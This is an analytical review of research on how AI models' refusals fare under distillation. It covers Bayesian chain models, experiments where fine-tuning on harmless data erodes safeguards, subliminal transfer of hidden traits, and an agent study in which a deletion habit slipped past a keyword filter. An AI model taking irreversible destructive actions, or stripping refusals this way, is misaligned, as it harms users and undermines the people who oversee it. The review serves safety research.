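A two-state example shows how quickly a teacher's influence can fade. Suppose there are only two kinds of model. A refusing model declines a harmful request 90% of the time and a complying model declines it 10%, so either kind gives the uncharacteristic answer 10% of the time (the noise). Every student has a prior of 0.2 for "refuse" and 0.8 for "comply", and learns from one answer to a harmful prompt. The first teacher is a refusing model.

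With probability 0.9, the first student sees a refusal. Its posterior probability for "refuse" is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.692$$

With probability 0.1 it happens to see a harmful answer, and the posterior is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 0.027$$

The student samples from its posterior, so its overall probability of becoming a refusing model is

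$$0.9 \times 0.692 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.63$$

For later steps, we also need the chance that a complying teacher produces a refusing student. Swapping the weights gives 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 0.09. If *r*ₙ is the probability that the model after *n* steps is a refusing one, these two figures lead to

$$r_n = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.532^{\,n}$$

The probability falls to 0.43 after two steps and 0.32 after three, and tends to 0.20. If the chain begins with a complying teacher, the probability rises towards the same figure, reaching 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 after one, two and three steps.

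Harmless prompts speed up the forgetting, which is the coverage argument in Bayesian form. Both kinds of model respond to a request for a cake recipe in the same way, so the response is no evidence about which kind the teacher is, and the posterior equals the prior. If every prompt is harmless, the probability drops to 0.20 at the first step and stays there.

The chain approaches the prior more slowly when each student sees more evidence. If each student sees three answers to harmful prompts, the probability after one step is 0.89, and the gap between the chain and the prior takes about five steps to halve, compared with about one step when each student sees one answer. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain need not lose the influence of its starting point if the amount of training data grows slightly and steadily at each step.

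The direction of the drift depends on the prior. If the starting models had strong safety training, with a prior of 0.8 for "refuse", a chain with a reckless first teacher would drift towards refusal.

### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could also choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, a student that sees a refusal gives "refuse" a posterior of 0.692, so it always chooses "refuse". If every prompt is harmful, this preserves the safeguard better than sampling does, and half the models refuse in the long run. But if half the prompts are harmless, a student that sees a harmless answer relies on its prior and always chooses "comply". About 8% of models then refuse in the long run, compared with the prior of 20%.

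The table gives the probability that a model is a refusing one, in a chain whose first teacher refuses:

| How each student learns | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, one answer to a harmful prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Samples, one answer, half of prompts harmless | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Samples, three answers to harmful prompts | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
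| Picks the likeliest, one answer to a harmful prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Picks the likeliest, one answer, half of prompts harmless | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

For learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives the same long-run figures for any prior for "comply" between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.9, one refusal is too little evidence to outweigh the prior, and refusal disappears at the first step.

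Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a much larger amplification in a model of grammar. Their artificial languages assigned four meanings to four classes. A language was fully regular if all its meanings fell into one class. The learners' prior gave the four fully regular languages a combined probability of only 2.3%. This rose to 58% after a long chain in which each learner saw ten examples, and to 84% when each saw three. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, likewise concludes from a 2007 version of this model that a bias has to exist but its strength makes no difference, and that less data per learner amplifies it more. Applied to AI models, this suggests that even a slight tendency to comply in the starting models could come to dominate a long succession of models if few refusals pass from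 each one to the next.

### How well the chain model fits fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune models by gradient descent, not Bayesian sampling. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can count as a way of finding the most likely hypothesis, which would make the last two rows of the table more relevant than the others. Even those rows fit fine-tuning only loosely. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are still far from the ideal Bayesian learners in the theory.

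Ren, Guo and colleagues give the closest formal link in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They show that, under certain assumptions, language models that learn from examples in their prompts act like learners that pick the most likely hypothesis, and that a long chain of such models settles on a peak of the shared prior. They argue only by analogy that fine-tuning, which changes the weights, should push in a similar direction, because it also makes a model more likely to produce its predecessor's outputs.

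Their version includes a filter between steps that rules out some hypotheses, and the chain settles on a peak among those that remain. This matters for safeguards because intermediaries filter the outputs they train on. An intermediary who deletes refusals at every step pushes the chain towards compliance, even if the starting models are cautious. Deleting harmful answers instead can preserve refusal even when the prior favours compliance.

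Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, fine-tuned two open-weight models over ten generations, each time starting from the same base model and training it on up to 50,000 passages from the previous generation. As the theory predicts, rare forms disappeared before common ones. But a measure of how systematically sentence structure followed meaning rose for three generations, to 0.47, before falling to 0.31 by the tenth, so a short chain can move in the opposite direction from a long one. They describe the link with Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. The study measured features of language rather than refusals, but refusals are rare in ordinary traffic, so the loss of rare forms is a reason to expect them to be vulnerable.

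The assumption of a shared prior is probably the least realistic one for AI companies, which build on different starting models. According to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, earlier work found that when learners with different biases share a chain, the stronger biases win out. In the two-state example, suppose the first student still has a prior of 0.2 for "refuse", but a more cautious company builds the second student with a prior of 0.8. The probability of refusing is then 0.63 after the first step and 0.71 after the second, so the second student is more likely to refuse than the model it learned from.

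Real chains of distillation are probably also short, and a student may see hundreds of refusals, whereas the student in the example sees only one. The long-run result is therefore a poor forecast for any particular copy of a copy. We can more safely conclude that each step gives the student's starting model another chance to influence the outcome, and that its influence is greatest when the data contain few refusals.

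### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to predictions about the harmful-compliance rate, and about knowledge, that researchers can check by changing one part of the process at a time:

- With harmless data only, changing the starting model should change the student's compliance rate a great deal. Replacing a careful teacher with a reckless one should change it little, unless teacher and student share a starting model. A large effect from unrelated teachers would count against the coverage argument.
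- A student of harmless outputs should usually refuse about as often as its starting model, or less often. If the cause is fine-tuning in general, harmless answers written by people should do similar damage.
- Adding the teacher's refusals to the data should lower the compliance rate, and a few should be enough if the starting model already had safety training. Deleting the refusals but keeping the teacher's helpful answers to borderline requests should produce a less safe student than leaving those requests out.
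- Where the teacher lacks dangerous knowledge, the student's knowledge should match its starting model's. If the student gives vague answers on the subject but its starting model knew it well, a little further fine-tuning should bring the knowledge back.
- In a succession with few refusals at each step, later students should increasingly resemble their own starting models. More refusals per step should slow this down, and a cautious starting model late in the chain should partly reverse it.

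## Experiments that train a student on harmless outputs only

The coverage argument implies that a student trained only on harmless answers should learn none of its teacher's refusals and may lose some of its own. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide relevant evidence. One copied a medical model, another distilled small chat models that already refused harmful requests, and the third used a Chinese model to teach finance to an American one. None of them found the teacher's refusals in the student. The students varied widely in how well they kept their own refusals, and the most striking result is the hardest to interpret.

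### A medical model copied for about $12

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical language model Meditron-7B as if they had only API access to it. They sent it 48,000 medical questions from four public datasets, saved the answers, and randomly selected 25,000 harmless question-answer pairs as training data.

The student was LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Jahan and Sun trained it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. Training took 16 hours on a single graphics processor, and they put the cost at about $12.

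They then gave the teacher, the starting model and the student the same 50 harmful prompts, which they had written themselves. The prompts covered ten subjects, including forged prescriptions, self-harm and biological weapons. LLaMA Guard, a model that classifies text, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Jahan and Sun also counted how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of declining:

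| Model | Failed to refuse | Gave an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| LLaMA-3 8B (starting model) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| Distilled student | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |

The student gave the most unsafe answers, but for several reasons the data don't fully support Jahan and Sun's conclusion that medical skill transfers while safety collapses.

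The teacher, Meditron, gave unsafe answers to two thirds of harmful prompts, so it had little safety to pass on, although the paper describes it as safety-aligned. By this measure it was less safe than the student's starting model, so even a student that copied it perfectly would have become less safe.

The two columns are also hard to reconcile. If Meditron declined 43 prompts and gave unsafe answers to 33, at least 26 of its answers must count as both a refusal and unsafe. Some answers may have been both, such as a warning followed by harmful detail. Or the classifier may have reacted to the dangerous question as well as to the answer, in which case the unsafe figures are too high for all three models. The teacher appears much safer than the starting model in one column and clearly less safe in the other.

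Fifty prompts is a small sample, and the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of unsafe answers overlap slightly, at roughly 74–93% for the student and 52–78% for the teacher. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt is more informative. Jahan and Sun report that the classifier gave the two models different verdicts on 10 prompts. The student had exactly 10 more unsafe answers than the teacher, so in all 10 cases the student's answer must have been the one judged unsafe. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 500 tries. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance in the choice of prompts, though it could still come from classifier error or a quirk of one training run.

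The same count of verdicts weakens the claim that the student picked up none of the teacher's safety behaviour. The student's verdicts matched the teacher's on 40 prompts and the starting model's on only 28, so by this measure the student moved towards its teacher and overshot it.

The student also probably didn't have much of a safeguard to lose. Meta released LLaMA-3 8B both as a pre-trained model and in a version with safety training, and the paper calls its starting model the "base model". That model refused only 11 of the 50 prompts. At least 16 of its answers were substantive but safe, as one might expect from a model that tends to ramble when asked a question. If so, training on 25,000 answers may mainly have taught it to answer questions directly, including harmful ones. The danger to users would be just as real, but it would come from a gain in ability rather than the loss of a refusal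 habit.

### What the medical study's other tests add

For a larger test, Jahan and Sun had another model, Vicuna-13B, rewrite harmful prompts about 100 times each, and used 5,000 of the results. The student gave unsafe answers to 65% of them, the teacher to 49% and the starting model to 48%. This supports the finding that the student was the least safe of the three, but not the ranking of the other two, which were almost level here. Because the 5,000 prompts were variations on a few dozen requests, they are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate requests would be.

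The paper's breakdown of these answers by type of harm contains an error. The appendix lists 1,736 unsafe answers for the student, but since 65% of its answers were unsafe, that is the number of safe ones. The totals for the teacher and the starting model contain the same mistake. With the correct totals, "specialised advice", such as dosages and medical procedures, accounts for 52% of the student's unsafe answers, 50% of the teacher's and 39% of the starting model's. The paper's percentages had suggested a much bigger difference between student and teacher. The corrected ones suggest that the student had picked up Meditron's tendency to give medical advice.

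The evidence that medical skill transferred is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Jahan and Sun measured how closely the student's answers to harmless questions resembled the teacher's, but did not report how many medical questions it answered correctly. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, the student scored 0.42 and the same model before distillation scored 0.50, so by this measure distillation made the student less like its teacher. On another measure, the student scored slightly higher than the original model, 0.35 to 0.32.

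Students trained on more data generally gave more unsafe answers. The starting model answered 23 of the 50 prompts unsafely, and a student trained on 1,000 pairs from one collection answered 34 unsafely. For students trained on the full mixture, the number was 38 with 5,000 pairs and 43 with either 10,000 or 25,000. This is what one would expect if the spillover argument is right.

But the same pattern would appear if doctors had written the answers. Jahan and Sun did not train a student on human-written answers to the same questions, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of copying Meditron from that of fine-tuning on medical questions.

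### Students that already refused

A later study, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), includes that control, and its students had been through safety training. It used three pairs of chat models, each from a single family, with the larger model teaching the smaller. The Llama models had 8 billion and 3 billion weights, the Gemma models 9 billion and 2 billion, and the Qwen models 7 billion and 3 billion.

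The students were trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers from a public collection. The loss gave equal weight to reproducing the reference answers and to matching the teacher's probabilities for each token. This is white-box distillation, so the students received more information about their teachers than they would have from the teachers' text alone.

The researchers focused mainly on the prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model sees it. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. A plain template uses only ordinary words, such as the lines "Instruction" and "Response". The researchers trained students with each template and then tested them all with the chat template, which most people would use.

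They report harmful-compliance rates on several tests. SORRY-Bench has 440 basic prompts covering 44 kinds of unsafe request, and the version of HarmBench they used has 320 harmful tasks with five prompts each. The figures below are percentages, and the control column shows students that trained on the reference answers alone, with no teacher:

| Student and test | Before training | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
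|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests, by 4 to 35 points. The students still refused many harmful prompts, and even Gemma, the worst affected, refused about half of those in SORRY-Bench. On two other tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no distilled student complied with more than 11% of the harmful prompts.

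The control suggests that much of the damage did not come from the teacher. Qwen's safeguards weakened about as much when it trained on the reference answers alone, and so did Gemma's on SORRY-Bench. This matches the theoretical prediction for damage caused by fine-tuning in general. The main exception is Llama on HarmBench, where the teacher's signal added 17 points to the damage from fine-tuning.

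### How much the template mattered

In the plain format, most rates stayed within about 3 points of their starting values. The outlier was again Llama, whose rate on HarmBench rose by almost 18 points. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the training with two other loss formulas for measuring the mismatch between teacher and student. The rise nearly vanished, leaving rates of 12.6% and 12.5%, so the original formula probably caused it. Most of the damage in the chat format remained with the other formulas, although it was often smaller.

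The template also affected the network's internal activity. The researchers took the difference between the average activity that harmful and harmless prompts produced as a "refusal direction", the axis along which the model separates the two. They then measured how similar this direction was before and after training, where 1 means no change. After plain-format distillation the similarity was at least 0.97 for every student. After chat-format distillation it was 0.75 for Llama and about 0.53 for the other two. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-format students reduced their harmful compliance, in two cases to zero. Chat-format training seems to have disrupted the internal mechanism of refusal as well as changing how answers begin.

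A developer who trains a student in the plain format to keep its refusals may get a less useful model, because the plain-format students learned less. The researchers measured usefulness by how far a student's answers overlapped with reference answers. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 in the plain format, compared with 30.2 in the chat format. The students may have kept their refusals partly because the training had little effect on how they behaved in a chat.

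Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student was less useful than the one trained in the chat format without a teacher, yet complied more often on HarmBench. But their argument depends on the 29.8% figure, which nearly vanished under the other two loss formulas, so the explanation remains possible.

Testing the students in the plain format revealed a second problem. In this format, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 20% before distillation, 41% after plain-format training and 72% after chat-format training. The plain-format Qwen student did slightly worse than the chat-format one. Some of the damage therefore remained, and the chat-format test had missed it. Anyone who runs an open-weight student can leave out the chat markers, so the remaining damage matters in practice.

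Mixing the formats helped a little. With half of the examples in each format, the Gemma student gained nearly all of the extra usefulness (29.6), while its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 39% instead of 51%. The 39% rate is still more than twice its starting rate.

The erosion appears to depend on both the teacher and the student using the chat format, though the researchers attribute it mainly to the student's training format. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the chat format, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. Gemma reached 53% with no teacher, so the teacher's probabilities in the plain format may have preserved the student's refusals.

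It is less clear how cautious the teachers were. As released, the Llama and Gemma teachers complied with 13% and 12% of SORRY-Bench prompts, less often than their students did before distillation. If the students had picked up that caution, they should have complied less often after distillation, but in the chat format they complied more often. However, one of the paper's tables describes the teachers as fine-tuned before distillation. Fine-tuning in the chat format raised the larger Gemma model's compliance rate from 12% to 46%, so a teacher fine-tuned this way would have had far fewer refusals to pass on.

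The study trained only small students, on one collection of harmless instructions, and used LoRA for every run. Automated judges scored the answers. The researchers expect full fine-tuning to show the same pattern, but they didn't test it. They also didn't try mathematics or programming data, which developers often collect from stronger models.

### DeepSeek's political refusals

It is hard to tell whether a student inherited its safety refusals from its teacher, because most chat models already have them. Political refusals are easier to trace. If an American model begins to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square after training with a Chinese teacher, the teacher is the most likely source.

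The AI company CTGT ran such a test in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, described the method in a Hacker News post under the username cgorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The student attempted a finance problem, and the system found where its reasoning went wrong and inserted a hint there. The student continued from the hint, and training used roughly the next 100 tokens. The researchers also trained a version in which GPT-OSS wrote its own hints.

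The test for political avoidance used 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from another country, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. A model that is vague about everything would do equally badly on both questions in a pair, so the gap between the two scores isolates avoidance of Chinese subjects.

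On the 76 core political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 45.5 points. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a vendor's summary of the study, gives the gaps for the other models: 0.4 points for the untouched GPT-OSS, 0.3 for the version that taught itself, and −1.4 for the student taught by DeepSeek. In his post, cgorlla said that every student was within 1 point of its starting model. By Penligent's figures, the DeepSeek-taught student moved 1.8 points, but towards more openness, so the discrepancy does not affect the result. Semafor reports that, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

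The teacher's avoidance was real, and *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a separate test of how readily models help with political messaging, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests and 18% of those critical of China, the largest gap among 19 models. Filters at the company hosting a model can cause some of this avoidance, but CTGT ran the weights on its own machines after a hosting service blocked some of its questions, so at least part of the avoidance it measured must have been in the model itself.

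Critics in the discussion under cgorlla's post called the result obvious, because the training data contained nothing about Chinese politics. A defender of the study replied that the data left out politics by design. Had it included political questions, any avoidance in the student could have been plain imitation, and the study could not have shown whether traits leak through unrelated material. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues found such leaks in some settings in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026). Gorlla expected no transfer in his study, because the teacher and student had different starting weights.

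The defence is fair, but the test was mild. According to Penligent, the pipeline used 220 training prompts and a few hundred examples, a tiny amount for a model with 120 billion weights. The student also trained on its own continuations of short hints, not on whole answers from DeepSeek, so its training data contained little of the teacher's writing. The self-taught version did about as well at finance, which suggests that the teacher had little effect of any kind. Training a student on tens of thousands of complete DeepSeek answers would be a much harder test.

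CTGT's own study also covers only one narrow task and one pair of models. The company sells distilled models and benefits if people trust them, though Semafor reports that it does not build its commercial models from Chinese ones. CTGT published its prompts and scoring code, so others can check the measurements or repeat them with another pair of models.

The newspaper article *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, August 2026) describes new research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit its censorship. This conflicts with the result above only if those answers avoided political subjects. Otherwise, the student was imitating what it saw, as the coverage argument predicts.

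The experiment doesn't support the Semafor reporter's conclusion that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too. Nobody removed anything from DeepSeek, and the student never acquired DeepSeek's avoidance. CTGT also did not test whether the student still refused dangerous requests as often as GPT-OSS had before the finance training.

### Refusals that arrive and refusals that stay

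The three experiments look contradictory if one asks only whether safety survived. In the medical study it seems to collapse, and in the finance study nothing seems to happen. They fit together better as answers to two separate questions:

| Experiment | Did the teacher's refusals arrive? | Did the student keep its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and Sun | No. The teacher declined 43 of 50 prompts and the student 3 | Mostly not, but the starting model declined only 11 |
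| Budathoki and colleagues | No sign of it, though the teachers may have lost refusals themselves | In part. Compliance rose by 4 to 35 points in the chat format |
| Yu and colleagues | No. The political gap was 45.5 points for the teacher and −1.4 for the student | Not tested on dangerous requests |

The finance study gives the clearest evidence of the three on whether refusals transfer, because its starting model had almost no political avoidance that could be mistaken for the teacher's. All three studies are consistent with the coverage argument. But none used a teacher and student with the same starting weights, which is where theory leaves most room for hidden transfer. Even the Llama, Gemma and Qwen pairs were models of different sizes. The finding that a teacher's refusals do not transfer should therefore not be extended to a company that distils a model into another copy of the same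 base.

The template study provides the strongest evidence on whether a student keeps its own refusals, because its students clearly refused requests before training and it included students trained without a teacher. Students did lose refusals, though unevenly, and fine-tuning alone could produce many of these losses. A careful teacher therefore doesn't reliably protect a student's refusals when all the prompts are harmless. None of these experiments replaced a cautious teacher with a reckless one while keeping the prompts the same, which would be a more direct test. Developers who compare a student with its starting model should use more than one prompt format.

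None of the three measured whether the student had become more capable of causing harm, which is what matters for protection. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in January 2026 that training a student on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can still increase this capability.

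## Experiments on traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which the coverage argument does not predict. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data contained no mention of animals. If a preference for owls can pass through numbers, a habit of refusing dangerous requests might pass through recipes or mathematics answers.

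### From number sequences to a favourite animal

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud's group had used. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message, to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers 30,000 times. The researchers filtered out anything that was not a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the remaining lists.

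The student was a fresh copy of the same model, trained on the lists without the system prompt. A control student trained on lists that the same model produced when it had no preference, so any general effect of training on numbers should appear in both students.

The students generally named their teacher's animal more often than the controls did, as in the original study, though Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly. The Qwen2.5-7B control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%. The Qwen controls declined to name any politician 20–25% of the time, and students of politician-favouring teachers declined less often. Ministral-8B, a third model, showed almost no effect.

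The result also depends on details of training and testing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised a Qwen student's rate of mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when they trained and tested it with Qwen's default system prompt. The same student's rate was only 12.9% when they left the prompt out of the test. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so LoRA is not necessary.

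Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the data with a random draw that preserved only those frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5–36% in the OLMo family. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that a simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-favouring teacher's lists from the control lists, though a bias too faint to notice in one list may still add up over thousands.

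### Why the student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher has since changed slightly and the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher and will normally move it closer. The student then also moves towards the teacher's other traits.

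A short calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by Δ, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta$$

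The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its answers to the training prompts. If that change was a small training step towards refusing harmful requests and the overlap is positive, the student also takes a small step towards refusing them. The training prompts need not be about refusal, but they affect *J* and therefore how strongly training moves the student towards refusal.

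*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first step, not a whole training run in which the teacher has moved far from the shared start. The guarantee also assumes that the student has access to the teacher's full outputs. A student that trains on text receives only samples of them, so the pull holds on average, and single examples can point the other way.

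Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull towards the teacher's trait lasts over many training steps. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The pull towards digit recognition was tiny but positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This is good causal evidence, though for a far simpler network than a language model.

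### Students with a different starting model

The theorem does not guarantee this when the two models start from different weights. Their outputs then differ for many reasons besides the teacher's new trait, and the same change in weights can have different effects in the two networks. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer does occur between such models but is usually much weaker. They trained thousands of students on number lists and measured the probability each student assigned to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and the median increase among those that did. "Initial weights" here means the random numbers from which pre-training began.

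| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some pairs of different models showed large effects, up to 86 points for Pythia models with the same initial weights and up to 61 points for those with different initial weights. But the strongest results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would avoid.

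However, when the student could use the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs that shared a model. In this white-box setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different models.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why most transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a model. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to a network's internal activity to push its behaviour in a particular direction. They found that the teacher's system prompt acted much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers gave the student a similar one. Different models represent the same concept with different patterns, so a trace of one model's pattern has little effect on another. Preferences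 with no effective steering vector, such as those for raccoons and frogs in Qwen, did not transfer.

By that test, refusal is a good candidate for transfer, because a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls it.

### How much weakened refusal passes on

Konig and colleagues used this direction in June 2026 to measure how much damage to a teacher's refusals reaches the student. They partly suppressed the direction in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, while the models answered harmless prompts. Starting from up to 1,000 prompts, they discarded repetitive or broken answers and trained students from the same two models on the rest. The control students trained on answers to the same prompts from the undamaged teachers. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on 100 test prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

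| Suppression of refusal | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Llama teacher | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

The experiment's transfer ratio is the student's increase over its control, divided by the teacher's increase. At the strongest setting, the ratio was 0.61 for Qwen, calculated as (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

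The increases at the strongest settings are too large to come from chance in the choice of prompts, but their cause is less certain. The training data were ordinary prose, so the students may have copied a visibly more compliant tone rather than a hidden signal. The researchers also did not test a teacher disturbed in a random direction, which would have shown whether any comparable disturbance weakens the student's safeguards. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the safety test were incoherent, so the 0.20 row is a better guide for that model.

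Other studies found that harmful tendencies pass between copies of a model. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on its filtered, off-topic outputs (*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*). The control student gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7% for one trained on 40,000, so a test on a small sample of the data could miss the problem. In *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained on safe data from an unsafe teacher gave unsafe answers to laboratory-safety questions 48.6% of the time, compared with 18.3% with a regular teacher and 20.3% with no training.

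The subject of the training data also affects how much of a trait passes to the student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used Llama teachers that gave harmful advice or criticism in 83% of answers on average. Students gave such answers 58% of the time when trained on the teachers' harmless-looking answers to everyday requests, and 26% of the time when trained on the teachers' mathematics answers. The original model gave them 7% of the time.

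Askin and colleagues also tested the reverse by taking students that had learned to give harmful answers and training them on a well-behaved teacher's answers to ordinary requests. The students returned almost to their original behaviour. This is encouraging for safeguards, but those students had been through safety training before the researchers corrupted them, and the researchers did not filter visibly responsible advice out of the data. A student that had never learned to refuse might gain much less.

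### A deletion habit in filtered agent records

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. They then gave it harmless tasks, such as listing records or writing reports, and saved 400 of its plans. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "remove" and "erase". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans, which numbered between 64 and 245 across three repetitions.

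The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a milder action. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates in the three repetitions were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so the average is only a rough guide.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with deletion. A control student reached 6.9% after learning from a teacher that had practised the same tasks with reversible actions, and another reached 16.4% after learning from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. All these teachers wrote short plans that went straight to an action, and their students picked up that style. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the tools worked and the agent could investigate first. The students of the deletion teacher irreversibly destroyed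 something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control with reversible actions and 6.4% for the original model. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the teacher's habit of deleting.

How the habit got through the filter is unknown. A second language model checked 1,200 of the remaining plans and found only one more to remove, and transfer did not fall after this check. The filtering may itself have conveyed information about the habit, because it deleted up to 84% of the plans and so changed which tasks remained. But the habit also transferred in larger models, where the filter removed few plans.

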